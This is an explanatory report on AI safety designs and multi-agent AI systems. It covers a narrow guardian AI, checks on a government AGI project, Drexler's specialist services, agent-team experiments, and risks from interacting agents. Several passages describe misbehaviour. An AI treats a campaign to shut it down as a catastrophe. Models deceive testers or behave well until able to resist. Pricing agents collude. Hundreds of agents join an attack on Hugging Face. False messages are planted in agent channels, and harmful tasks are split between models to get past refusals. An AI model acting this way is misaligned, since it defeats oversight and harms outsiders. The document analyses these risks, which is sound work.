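Some of these dangers come from giving one AI too many jobs. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent singleton that people would hardly notice because it would enforce only a few background conditions, such as security. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the reader Sebastian Hagen suggested a goal along the lines of letting human development continue normally but blocking existential catastrophes. If someone secretly built a dangerous AI, Hagen's system would sabotage the project or contain the result, and it could do so by interfering with hardware rather than attacking people.

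This design would leave decisions about things like wheat and schools to people, so the AI's everyday mistakes would matter less. It also fits Bostrom's argument from black balls. He stresses that the argument supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, and to settle interstate disputes that could devastate civilisation.

But a narrow job can require very broad powers. The AI would have to be able to look inside any building on Earth to stop a secret bioweapon, and it would have to be stronger than a hostile superpower to stop one. Only its goals would keep it from using those powers for something else, so the design still depends on getting alignment right the first time. The AI would also have to decide what counts as a catastrophe. It might count a campaign to shut it down as one, since someone could build the next catastrophic technology once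 the AI was gone.

### Safety features for a government-run project

Another reply is to put strong checks on the people who build the AI and to increase the AI's powers in stages. Hastings-Woodhouse develops this approach for a scenario in which the US government has taken control of AGI development, without taking a position on whether the government should do so.

Hastings-Woodhouse announces four priorities for the project but sets out only three. The first is to keep assessing how difficult alignment is. The second is to keep open the option of abandoning the race if the evidence suggests that nobody can build AGI safely. The third is to plan from the start for what comes after AGI, including how to use a decisive advantage without resorting to violence or taking away other countries' sovereignty. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that this last task may be impossible, in which case the project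 should prioritise diplomacy.

There are also seven safety features:

| Feature | What it would involve | Which failures it could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Regular reports on dangerous capabilities, an emergency channel to the president, and protection for staff who dissent | Misalignment and other flaws that staff notice |
| Pause protocols | Technical staff can halt a training run, and resuming it requires evidence of safety | Misalignment, while people can still stop the AI |
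| Board oversight | Civilian experts have legal power to block training runs and new permissions | Misalignment, and leaders who take reckless technical risks |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team looks for holes in the safety work, and another estimates the chance of catastrophe | Hidden flaws and overconfidence |
| Geopolitics division | A separate body tracks rival countries and plans for crises, including a coup inside the project | Mistaken leaders, and to some extent bad ones |
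| Verification project | Scientists develop ways to check that countries are keeping to an AI treaty | Pressure to race, which makes every other failure more likely |
| Automated research plan | The board limits the AI's authority and how much it may speed up research | Loss of human oversight |

Under the proposal, staff would request a pause through one designated person, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The emergency channel would be modelled on CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. The body that tracks rivals would be separate from the teams building AGI, so that nobody could exaggerate a foreign threat to justify going faster. Several Manhattan Project scientists later believed that inaccurate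 assessments of German and Soviet progress had led them to take too many risks.

These features help most with the problem of having only one try. The board would have to approve each major step by a supermajority: starting the main training run, moving on to later training, using the model inside the project, and giving it access to more systems or data. Each time, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe for that use. This would catch many ordinary mistakes while they were still small. It would work less well against a model that behaved perfectly until it had enough access to resist.

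Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that models may deceive their testers, and that nobody can yet write a full safety case for a model much more advanced than those of 2025. If the project followed its own rules, it would probably have to stop, perhaps for a long time. A single national project could stop without a domestic competitor overtaking it, although *Should there be just one western AGI project?* points out that its teams might still race each other. Foreign competitors would be a bigger obstacle, which is why the verification project matters so much.

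The other failures are harder to address. Limits on the model's permissions would keep some errors from spreading. Congress and government auditors could correct the project from outside, but they belong to the same country, and foreign governments would lose most of their influence once the project had a decisive advantage. Only the planning for what comes after AGI deals with the danger of values becoming permanent, and Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the concentration of power largely outside the paper's scope. The board's authority would deliberately be limited to technical safety. It could block a model it considered unsafe, but it would have no vote on how a president used a model that passed.

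## Can many specialist systems do the work of one general system?

The dangers of a single general AI system would matter less if nobody needed to build one. A group of narrower systems might cover the whole range of human work, just as a hospital can treat almost any illness even though none of its doctors could do so alone.

### General ability from narrow services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) is a book-length account of how many specialist systems could do the work of one general system, an approach Drexler called Comprehensive AI Services. He was arguing against the common assumption that superintelligence would be one agent that rewrites itself and pursues goals in the world. He pointed out that people value AI for the tasks it does, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and that no particular task needs every ability at once.

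The services in Drexler's model do bounded tasks, which have a definite input and output, limited resources and an end point. Translation is one of his main examples. An excellent translation system might need deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but its job is still to turn one text into another, and acquiring money or avoiding shutdown wouldn't help it do that. Training it harder for quality and speed would only focus it more on translating.

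A fixed list of services could never be general, because people keep wanting new ones. Drexler answers that services can also develop new services. If a port wanted a system to predict when its cranes will break, one service would work out what the port needs and ask about anything unclear. Others would propose designs, train and test them, and upgrade the finished product when users complained. The crane predictor itself wouldn't need to know how to build AI. AI research also consists of tasks, so services could gradually take it over, and AI could improve AI without any system modifying itself.

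The collection as a whole then has general ability, though no single member does. Drexler imagines matching requests to services using a map on which similar tasks lie close together and each service covers an area. The system turns a request into a point on the map, represented by a list of numbers like those neural networks already use to represent meaning, and passes it to the service whose area is nearest. If no service covers the request, it goes to the services that build new services, which takes longer.

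Drexler thought this structure would be easier to check than one opaque agent. Engineers could test the crane predictor by itself, restrict the information it receives, and have a rival service look for flaws. But he didn't think it would be safe by default. He expected someone to use the services to build a dangerous agent unless people actively prevented it, and services that work closely together might start to behave like an agent that nobody intended.

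### What the critics got right

The main difficulty, as Ngo (2019) describes it in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, is that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single agent.

Ngo doubted that many complex tasks divide neatly. When he wrote about Drexler's ideas, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of them that changed as he wrote and drew on much else that he knew. It's hard to see how an idea-understanding service could pass that impression to an essay-writing service. People also use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If a thousand services need those faculties, it would probably be cheaper to build them once, in one system.

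Language models have largely proved Ngo right about this. Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. After GPT-4's release, he acknowledged that one general technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He accepted that this significantly weakened, but didn't decisively refute, his argument that a general agent would be more complicated than a collection of services. He also thought general agents might be easier to build than he had believed.

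But Drexler kept his account of how people would organise AI. Developers adapt a general model to a narrow job with extra training or instructions, which makes specialists cheaper to produce. In his revised view, the specialists can be one model in different roles rather than separate inventions.

Another objection is that users will want agents that act by themselves. Ngo argued that if a chief executive can't improve on one AI's strategy or another AI's execution of it, the company has no reason to keep the chief executive. It might then give the combined system an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler thought companies would be slower to hand over strategy than routine decisions, because the stakes are higher, speed matters less and people can evaluate the advice. According to Ngo, however, Drexler agreed that such a system would be dangerous.

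In programming, people already want agents that work unsupervised. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Anthropic's model worked on shared code without active human intervention. In nearly 2,000 sessions costing $20,000, they wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can compile the Linux operating system. But a corporate strategy is harder to test than a compiler, which programmers can check by running it.

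Ngo's last objection applies even if every service is narrow, because something has to decide which services to combine for a new task. An overseer that could do this for any task would need a broad understanding of the world and would have to carry out long plans. It would closely resemble the agent Drexler wanted to avoid, and it could use all the other services. Drexler might split the overseer into bounded services as well, but the split version would then have to keep up with rivals that hadn't been split.

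### AGI that nobody planned

Drexler described a way to organise AI, but Tomašev and colleagues argue that something similar could arise without anyone organising it, as separately built agents learn to delegate work to one another. In their financial-analysis example, one agent, the orchestrator, divides up the task and combines the other agents' results. With enough such groups, the network might become a patchwork AGI.

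The agents can run on the same model and differ in their tools or their scaffolding, the software that guides a model through a task. Scaffolding often makes a model better at one job and worse at others. The agents could also hire people for work they can't do themselves, such as repairing a machine. Tomašev and colleagues would still count such a network as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense, provided the agents set the goals and coordinated the work.

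One economic argument for specialist systems is that a top general model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses often choose a cheaper model that is good enough. Suppose a general model costs $1 per job, and a specialist costs 5 cents but succeeds only 80% of the time. If failures are obvious, a company can send those jobs to the general model and pay an average of 25 cents per job. If it has to spend 30 cents checking each answer, the average rises to 55 cents. If the specialist succeeds only 20% of the time, the average with checking is $1.15, which is more than the general model costs alone.

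Specialists therefore make most sense for routine work that is easy to check. Falling prices also weaken the case for using them. If every price in the example fell tenfold, the company's saving with checks would fall from 45 cents a job to 4.5 cents, but the company would still have to pay someone to keep the two systems working together. Tomašev and colleagues expect that specialists may remain slightly cheaper even then, but the saving might not cover that person's pay.

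Common standards can make agents easier to connect. The Model Context Protocol helps agents use outside tools, and Agent2Agent helps them communicate with one another. A network of agents will stay sparse if connecting them remains difficult, but it could grow quickly if connecting them becomes almost effortless. A better orchestrator could then suddenly make the network much more capable.

A single model has a release date, and its developer can test it before then. A patchwork AGI might have no clear moment of arrival, which is one reason Tomašev and colleagues want safeguards built into agent markets in advance. They suggest watching for these signs:

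- Groups of agents routinely solve problems that no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects to count as general.
- The hardest task that the best groups can complete keeps getting harder.
- New combinations of agents produce new kinds of ability at a growing rate.
- Some agents settle into stable clusters that exchange a lot of information and act as lasting "intelligence cores".

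The main sign is harder to apply than it looks, because a single agent may fail only for lack of a tool. For example, an agent that can't run code will fail at a financial analysis, but it may succeed if it can run code. A fair test would compare the group with one agent that has all the group's tools and an equal computing budget.

### A controlled test of agent teams

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to run that comparison. They gave a single agent and four kinds of team the same tools and instructions, and aimed to give them the same computing budget. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark.

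In independent teams, three agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. In centralised teams, an orchestrator assigned work to three agents and checked the results. In decentralised teams, three agents debated one another, and hybrid teams had both an orchestrator and some discussion between agents. These labels refer to which agents communicate with each other, not to who owns them.

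The percentage changes below are relative to the single agent's result. On financial research, for example, success rose from 34.9% to 63.1% of tasks, an improvement of 80.8%.

| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Change with a centralised team | Change with an independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial research) | 34.9% | +80.8% | about +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +0.2% | about −35% |
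| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (making items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −1.2% | about −11% |

The average change across all benchmarks and team designs was −0.3%, so the effect of a team depended almost entirely on the task. In financial research, one agent can read regulatory news while a second studies company filings and a third looks at operations. A single agent making a stone wall in Minecraft looks up the recipe, puts six blocks on the grid and crafts the wall. The teams assigned one agent to the recipe, another to an inventory that everyone could already see and a third to the crafting. Only the third agent's job was necessary, and their discussion used effort that could have gone into planning.

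The finance result fits the example from Tomašev and colleagues surprisingly well, but it doesn't show that specialist systems are better, because each team in the main experiment consisted of copies of one general model with different assignments.

It's also unclear how equal the budgets were. Kim and colleagues report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens (word fragments) per trial for every design. But their settings limited a single agent to 10 steps, while the three workers in a centralised team could take 45 in total. They also report that single agents had about three times as many successes per token as centralised teams, which is hard to reconcile with equal budgets and nearly equal average success rates. Extra computing may explain part of the finance gain.

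### When a good agent doesn't need colleagues

Kim and colleagues found that adding agents generally stopped helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. They derived this figure from an equation fitted to all 260 results. In simplified form, the benefit of adding agents is 0.040 − 0.236*P*, where *P* is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The benefit reaches zero when *P* is about 0.17, which they convert to a success rate of 45%.

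The general pattern is more reliable than the exact number. The true value behind the 0.040 estimate could plausibly be anywhere from −0.074 to 0.155, so the threshold could be much higher or lower. Decentralised teams also improved on Workbench by 5.6%, even though a single agent already solved 62.9% of those tasks.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives a simple model that could explain why such a threshold exists. For example, each round of discussion might persuade 20% of the agents with a wrong answer to switch to the right one, and 10% of those with the right answer to switch to a wrong one. If half the agents start out right, one round raises the share to 55%. If 80% start out right, it falls to 76%, because there are many more right agents to mislead than wrong agents to correct. The break-even point is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.1), or about 67%.

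The threshold therefore depends on how well the agents can recognise a correct answer. If discussion never led an agent to abandon a correct answer, it would never make a team worse, however good its members were.

### What "17.2 times the errors" means

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams of agents amplified errors 17.2 times, against 4.4 times for centralised teams. Both figures come from traces, the records of everything the agents did on the way to an answer. They estimate how much extra work the agents' coordination failures caused, so 17.2 does not mean 17 times as many wrong answers.

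The difference in final answers was far smaller. Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. Centralised teams failed on 53.7%, almost the same as single agents. The trace-level measure had no significant effect on success once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams.

Independent teams also had an unusual handicap, since the final step only joined their answers together. A majority vote would have caught some of the mistakes. The comparison is a good reason to check the agents' work, but it doesn't show that a central orchestrator must do the checking.

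The fitted equation has limited predictive power. It explained about 37% of the variation in success on combinations held back from the fitting (R² = 0.373). A much simpler version, which used only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reached 0.360, so the detailed measurements of coordination added very little. The equation was better at ranking the designs, and picked the best one in 87% of held-back cases from the six benchmarks.

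The equation was less accurate for newer models. Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash on web research, and the equation predicted that the hybrid team would do best with all three. Each time, a centralised or decentralised team did better. Compared with a single agent, the best team raised the score from 45% to 48% with GPT-5.2, from 36% to 50% with Gemini Pro and from 34% to 48% with Gemini Flash. GPT-5.2 was the strongest single agent and gained least, as the threshold would suggest, but all three models are well behind those of late 2026.

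### Teamwork or just more computing?

Five agents that discuss a question for three rounds make about 15 calls to a model. Comparing them with one agent that answers once is unfair, because the single agent could also make several attempts and take the most common answer. In data from Choi and colleagues that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time and a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time. A vote among five separate answers was right 74.7% of the time, so debating lost some of the benefit of having five agents.

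Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found the same pattern across nine studies. Teams scored an average of 4.2 percentage points lower than a single agent that could make repeated attempts or had a similar budget. However, *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports that debate beat repeated attempts by 1.3 points at a comparable budget, and that a layered mixture of five models beat them by 2.7. The mixture may have done best partly because different models make different mistakes.

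Conversation can help agents think even if they all have the same information, but it can give them new evidence about the answer only if each holds part of the evidence. Suppose three agents each see one coin, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. Any two of them can pool what they know and still do no better than guessing, but all three together can answer with certainty.

Agents that each hold part of the evidence are the clearest case of a group having an ability that none of its members has. But real agents may fail to use that ability. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi divided the evidence for a four-option question among copies of an open-weight model and had them debate, they did worse than random guessing. The copies had to recognise which facts mattered and share them, and apparently they often didn't.

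### Larger teams and newer models

Most of these experiments put models trained to work alone into teams. In *Avalon-M1*, by contrast, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work as an organisation. One copy acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight others, give them roles such as data engineer, and talk to them on a message board. All the copies use the same weights and receive the same reward for the group's result.

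With eight hires, the model's score on a set of hard mathematical proofs rose from 23.8% to 39.0%. It beat the single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks, by an average of 3.6 points across all 16, but it didn't improve on the coding benchmarks. When Zarov and colleagues put two other models into the same kind of organisation without this training, each did worse on 12 of the 16. Models seem to have to learn teamwork, so tests of untrained teams may underestimate what later teams can do.

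Much of the gain still came from extra computing, since a single agent that spent as many tokens thinking achieved about four-fifths of it. But the single agent had to do that thinking in sequence, and the researchers calculated that the organisation reached similar scores about three times as fast. On long tasks, organisations started more slowly while they hired and planned, and the smaller ones overtook the single agent after about 24 minutes.

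Speed matters most on very large projects. Anthropic used a team of agents to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in under two weeks, producing about six billion tokens. At an assumed but reasonable speed of 100 tokens a second, one agent would have needed nearly two years to write that much. Zarov and colleagues recount that OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents at once in the group that produced its final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about how fluids flow.

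The Fermat project also shows that a large team suits work that can be divided into separate tasks and checked automatically. Its agents used a platform called Prove2Me, which keeps a shared tree of mathematical statements and their dependencies. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory whose members helped build the platform, reports that the proof needed 29,500 intermediate theorems. An agent could work on one theorem without discussing the rest, and software checked every proof, so one agent's mistake couldn't spread unnoticed to the others. In most office work, people have to discuss their tasks with each other, and software can't check the results.

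*WybeCoder* (2026) found a similar result in a smaller experiment, which tested GPT-5 on writing programs together with proofs that they work. A team of agents that divided each problem into smaller goals kept benefiting from extra computing up to about 1,200 calls to the model. For agents that worked in sequence, starting a second attempt became better than continuing the first after about 22 calls.

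When a task has no natural divisions, communication between agents crowds out the work itself. In *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), programming teams of two sent an average of 6.1 messages per run, while teams of eight, which have 28 possible pairs instead of one, sent 71.3. Larger teams avoided some one-to-one messages by posting to everyone at once. Kim and colleagues, whose teams relied on direct exchanges, estimated that a fixed budget is spread too thin beyond three or four agents.

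That estimate isn't a general limit on team size. *AgentFugue* (2026) connected copies of one agent through a shared memory, and the quality of each copy's work levelled off at around five copies. In *AIRA_2* (2026), which tested AI research agents, the best number of agents grew with the square root of the computing budget. Quadrupling the budget called for twice as many agents, each working for twice as long, although the paper limits this result to its own design. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes running a small pilot first to estimate how many members of a team contribute independent evidence, since adding agents that mostly repeat one another won't help.

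### One general model in many roles

The evidence suggests that general models are more capable than collections of narrow ones. The agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem all ran on a general-purpose research model. Mixing models hasn't helped much. Kim and colleagues combined models of different strengths or from different companies in 13 web-research teams. On average, the centralised mixtures scored 12.6 points lower than teams using only the stronger model, while the decentralised mixtures scored 2 points higher.

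However, those teams combined general models, none of which had been trained for a particular trade. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Zarov and colleagues compared a general model with real specialist systems at equal cost. Specialist systems could still win a large share of everyday work by being cheaper, especially where mistakes are easy to catch.

Running one general model as many agents has worked best on large projects that divide into parts, particularly when software can check each part. A single agent is usually better for short tasks and for tasks where each step depends on the last. If time doesn't matter, letting one agent think for longer often brings most of the benefit of using many.

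This supports Drexler's view that general ability can come from an organised division of labour, but not his original expectation that the workers would be different systems. It also gives little support to the idea that AI will naturally end up with many owners. Carlini's 16 programmers, for example, were all copies of Claude under Anthropic's control, which makes the team a centralised design.

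The best technical reason to expect a patchwork of systems with many owners is that the owners have different information and tools. A bank won't give a rival its customers' records, and the law may bar a hospital from sharing its patients' records. An agent that needs both sets of records would have to deal with the bank's agent and the hospital's agent, even if all three ran on the same model.

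## What can go wrong when many AI systems interact?

A bank's agent and a hospital's agent can each do exactly what its owner wants and still produce a result that is bad for both owners, or for somebody else. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts such failures by whether the agents' goals match and whether people want the agents to cooperate. Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but choose incompatible actions. Conflict happens when their goals differ and they miss an outcome that would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, such as rival sellers keeping prices high.

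### Miscoordination: good habits that clash

Driving on either side of the road is safe if everyone uses the same side. Hammond and colleagues tested what happens when AI models follow different driving conventions. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they say drivers pull over to the left. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes (77.5%). Models without this training failed in 2 of 40 (5%).

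Agents that share a goal can usually coordinate by talking. One announces what it will do and the others fit in, since none of them gains by lying or by doing something else. But some emergencies leave no time to talk, and agents sometimes don't notice that they have understood a message differently. If an American firm's agent orders a delivery for 04/05, meaning 5 April, a British firm's agent may send the lorry on 4 May, and neither has any reason to ask which date was meant.

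### Conflict: when serving your owner hurts everyone

Imagine two companies that fish the same lake, each with an agent instructed to maximise profit. The table gives their yearly profits in thousands of pounds.

| | B fishes lightly | B fishes heavily |
|---|---|---|
| A fishes lightly | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 3, B earns 14 |
| A fishes heavily | A earns 14, B earns 3 | A earns 5, B earns 5 |

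If B fishes lightly, A earns 14 by fishing heavily instead of 10 by fishing lightly. If B fishes heavily, A earns 5 by fishing heavily instead of 3 by fishing lightly. A's agent therefore fishes heavily whatever it expects B to do, and B's agent reasons the same way. Each company earns 5, when each could have earned 10 if both had fished lightly. Neither agent has misunderstood its instructions, and aligning each one better with its owner would not change the outcome.

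The agents could do better if they expect to meet again. A's agent might fish lightly as long as B's does, but switch permanently to heavy fishing if B's agent ever cheats. B would gain 4 this year by cheating but lose 5 in every later year. With these numbers, B gains nothing overall by cheating if the chance of another season is always at least 4 in 9, or about 44%.

Groups of language models have not reliably managed shared resources. In GovSim, a set of tests that Hammond and colleagues describe, groups of agents shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. In a simulation by Rivera and colleagues, AI agents ran eight countries, and all five models tested escalated in some way, even when they had peaceful options.

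### Collusion without a conversation

The table for the lake could also describe two petrol stations. Charging a high price corresponds to fishing lightly, and undercutting the other station corresponds to fishing heavily. The same threat of retaliation that could save the lake would keep petrol expensive. Both stations would be better off, but drivers, who don't appear in the table, would pay more.

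In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that pricing algorithms can learn to collude without being instructed to. Their algorithms competed in a simulated market, where they tried out prices and learned from the resulting profits. They could not send messages, but each could see what the other had charged. They learned to keep prices above the competitive level. If one cut its price, the other did too, and both then gradually returned to high prices. This response made undercutting unprofitable.

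Price-setting software may have led to collusion between petrol stations in Germany, where stations began to adopt it widely in 2017. Assad and colleagues found that margins over wholesale prices rose by 28% in markets with two competing stations, and by 9% across all markets with some competition. In the two-station markets, margins rose only where both stations had adopted the software. This makes collusion a more likely explanation than better demand forecasts, which could also raise a station's margins.

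Competition law has trouble with algorithms that collude without an agreement, because regulators usually look for one. Hammond and colleagues point out that it's hard to say that a simple algorithm intends to collude.

Agents with the same owner can also cooperate in ways the owner doesn't want. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that in July 2026, agents that OpenAI had set to work separately on a test organised themselves, and about 700 of them joined an attack on an outside company, Hugging Face.

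### Cascades: when a mistake becomes evidence

An error does more damage if the next agent treats it as a fact. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or with a humorous tone. After each rewrite, they gave the model the new version and asked it ten factual questions about the original. It answered about 96% correctly at first, but less than 60% by the eighth rewrite.

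That works out at a loss of about 6% of the remaining correct answers with each rewrite, which an editor who checked only one step might not notice. Humorous rewriting invites mistakes, and newer models would probably make fewer. But even if each step lost only 1%, a chain of 50 steps would lose about 40%. Letting later agents consult the original article would help a great deal. (Errors also multiplied most in Kim and colleagues' teams when nothing compared the agents' answers.)

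Sensible reasoning can spread a mistake too, as economists showed in the early 1990s. Suppose 15 agents each have their own evidence about a yes-or-no question, and each agent's evidence points to the right answer 70% of the time. They answer one after another, and each sees the earlier answers. If the first two agents agree, the third should give the same answer even if its own evidence points the other way, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Every later agent should do the same, so the group never learns what the other 13 agents found.

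The group would settle on the wrong answer about 15.5% of the time (0.3² ÷ (0.3² + 0.7²)). If the same 15 agents had voted without seeing one another's answers, the majority would have been wrong only about 5% of the time, provided they didn't share faults.

People can start a cascade deliberately. Gu and colleagues found that one malicious image could spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents, in a number of steps that grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of affected agents doubled at every step, it would pass a million after 20 steps, and a network twice as large would need only one more step.

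### Safe agents, unsafe group

Developers usually test a model by itself. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that this isn't enough, because "a collective of safe agents is not a safe collective by default". Their paper is theoretical, but real cases fit their argument.

In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until both listed a biology textbook at $24 million. This can happen if one program always charges 0.998 times its rival's price, to be slightly cheaper, and the other charges 1.27 times its rival's price, perhaps because its owner has better reviews. Each rule is reasonable if the other price stays fixed, but together they raise the price by about 27% every round. At that rate, a $100 book would reach $24 million in just over 50 rounds.

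Feedback between automated systems can be serious in a fast-moving market. On 6 May 2010, the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-speed trading algorithms contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market, but did not cause it.

Groups of agents can also have dangerous abilities that their members lack. Jones and colleagues studied harmful tasks that need both skill and a willingness to do harm. A capable model refused the harmful parts, and a more permissive model lacked the skill for the difficult ones. On one task, writing vulnerable code, each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, but the pair succeeded 43% of the time when the researchers divided the work between them.

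The researchers had removed the weaker model's safeguards, so this doesn't quite show that two safe models can be unsafe together. But the weaker model was still fairly harmless on its own because it lacked skill, and testing it alone would have missed the danger. The capable model's developer couldn't have fixed the problem just by making it better at refusing harmful requests, because the parts of the task it received looked innocent.

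### Who is responsible?

In Tomašev and colleagues' financial analysis example, agents from four firms each do part of the job. Suppose that agent C misreads thousands as millions, agent D finds a striking trend in the result, and agent A puts it in a report. A client invests based on the report and loses money. Agent C made the original mistake, but A's owner sold the report without checking it, and D's owner might reasonably say that its agent correctly analysed the figures it received.

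According to Hammond and colleagues, it's often unclear who would be liable even when only one agent is involved. People are usually liable only if they had a duty to take reasonable care and failed to do so. If neither the developer nor the user intended the harm or should have expected it, perhaps nobody is liable. When they wrote in early 2025, courts had said little about what people should expect from AI agents.

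When several agents make a decision together, it may also be impossible to find one that changed the outcome. If five agents decide on a loan by majority vote and four wrongly approve it, the loan would still go through without any one of those four. Each of their owners could truthfully say that their agent made no difference to the result.

Existing law partly addresses this through joint and several liability, which lets a victim recover the whole loss from any one of the responsible parties. That party can then pursue the others for their shares. The client wouldn't have to work out how to divide the blame among the four firms. But the rule doesn't help if a court finds that none of them was careless, or if the firm with the money is in a country where the client can't sue.

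Uncertainty about blame can also make accidents more likely. People are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present, and Hammond and colleagues see a similar risk when many AI systems share a decision. If A's owner and C's owner each expect the other to check the figures, nobody checks them. A centralised design avoids this confusion among owners because one organisation runs every agent.

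### How much does the shape of the network matter?

Some groups of agents pass work along a line, and others let every agent talk to every other. Pierucci and colleagues describe a trade-off between the two. Dense networks coordinate quickly but also spread errors quickly, while sparse networks slow the spread of errors but make it harder for the group to correct itself.

In *MESA*, Li, Domico and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of planting false information in one communication channel at a time. In their customer-service test, five agents decided whether to approve requests such as refunds. One spoke to the customer, one read the database, one knew the company's policy, one handled transactions and one supervised. Each agent saw only the records its role required. The agents had 4 one-way channels between them when arranged in a chain, and 20 in a mesh, where every agent could message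 every other.

An attack counted as successful if it made the group fail a task it had previously got right. On average, attacks that corrupted one channel succeeded about 35% of the time in a chain and 10% in a mesh. In a chain, a false message from the database agent may be the only version of the facts the supervisor receives, whereas other agents in a mesh can contradict it.

Agents are also much harder to mislead about something they can check for themselves. When Li and colleagues had identical agents debate questions that all of them could see, the average attack success rate reached only 7%.

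The mesh's advantage is also smaller than it looks, because a mesh has 20 channels that could be corrupted, while a chain has 4. If each channel had a 1% chance of carrying false information, a chain would get about 1.4% of its cases wrong as a result (4 × 1% × 35%), and a mesh about 2% (20 × 1% × 10%). So a mesh is safer against an attacker who can reach only one channel, but may be less safe against faults that could appear in any channel.

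The most vulnerable 20% of channels accounted for 59% of successful attacks. MESA, the paper's method, is meant to identify these channels in advance from a map of the network and some trial runs without attacks. A detector monitoring the 20% of channels that MESA ranked highest prevented 32.2% of attacks, compared with 14.0% when it monitored randomly chosen channels. Even with MESA's ranking, about two-thirds of attacks still succeeded. The ranking could also help attackers, since attacks on the two highest-ranked channels succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 35% for two random channels.

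### Does structure matter more than the model?

The title of a May 2026 position paper makes a bolder claim. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, argue that safety depends on how agents interact, and not on the size or alignment of the models. ("Topology" here means who sees whose work, in what order, and how the group reaches a decision.)

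Researchers created 5,760 imaginary credit applications and gave them to four AI agents acting as a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. In one design, the agents answered in sequence, each saw all the earlier answers, and the last one made the decision. The researchers tried all 24 possible orders with two Llama models, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. In the other design, the four agents answered separately and a fifth agent acted as judge.

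| Result | 3-billion-parameter model | 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate in sequence, from the strictest order to the most lenient | 36.4% to 95.4% | 71.5% to 93.2% |
| Agreement between agents in sequence | About 90% | Over 99.9% |
| Errors that later agents corrected | About 20% | Under 0.1% |
| Approval rate with a judge, for applicants with low and high credit scores | 95% and 100% | 75% and 90% |

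With the larger model, changing only the order of the agents moved the approval rate by 21.7 percentage points, or about 1,250 of the 5,760 applications. Approval rates were lowest when the risk manager went first and highest when the data scientist did.

However, the results suggest that model size matters. The gap between the strictest and most lenient orders fell by almost two-thirds, from 59 points with the small model to about 22 with the large one, although Bajaj and colleagues write that sensitivity to order doesn't shrink as models grow. The small model's judge approved nearly everyone, which made its decisions useless to a lender, but the large model's judge still told good risks from bad ones.

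Their best evidence that larger models can make things worse is that these models corrected fewer errors. They conclude that larger models defer to whichever agent answers first. That may be right, but copies of one model reading the same application would often agree anyway. Comparing how often the agents agreed when they answered in sequence with how often they agreed when they answered separately would show how much of the agreement came from copying.

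Bajaj and colleagues kept the agents' instructions the same throughout and never varied their alignment, so the experiment can show that structure has an effect, but not whether alignment matters less. Changing the order also changed which agent had the final say, so some of the effect may come from authority rather than from the flow of information.

When several AI agents answer in turn, their order can affect the group's decision. One proposed precaution is for developers to test a group in several orders before using it for important decisions. Testing every order soon becomes impractical, since four agents can answer in 24 orders but ten can answer in more than 3.6 million. Developers would have to test a sample of orders or choose a design in which order doesn't matter.

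### Would better agents solve the problem?

Most of these experiments used models well behind those of late 2026, and better agents would probably avoid some of the failures. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as agents get better at communicating and predicting one another. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, which can get worse as agents become more capable, because in these cases the agents are pursuing their goals successfully.

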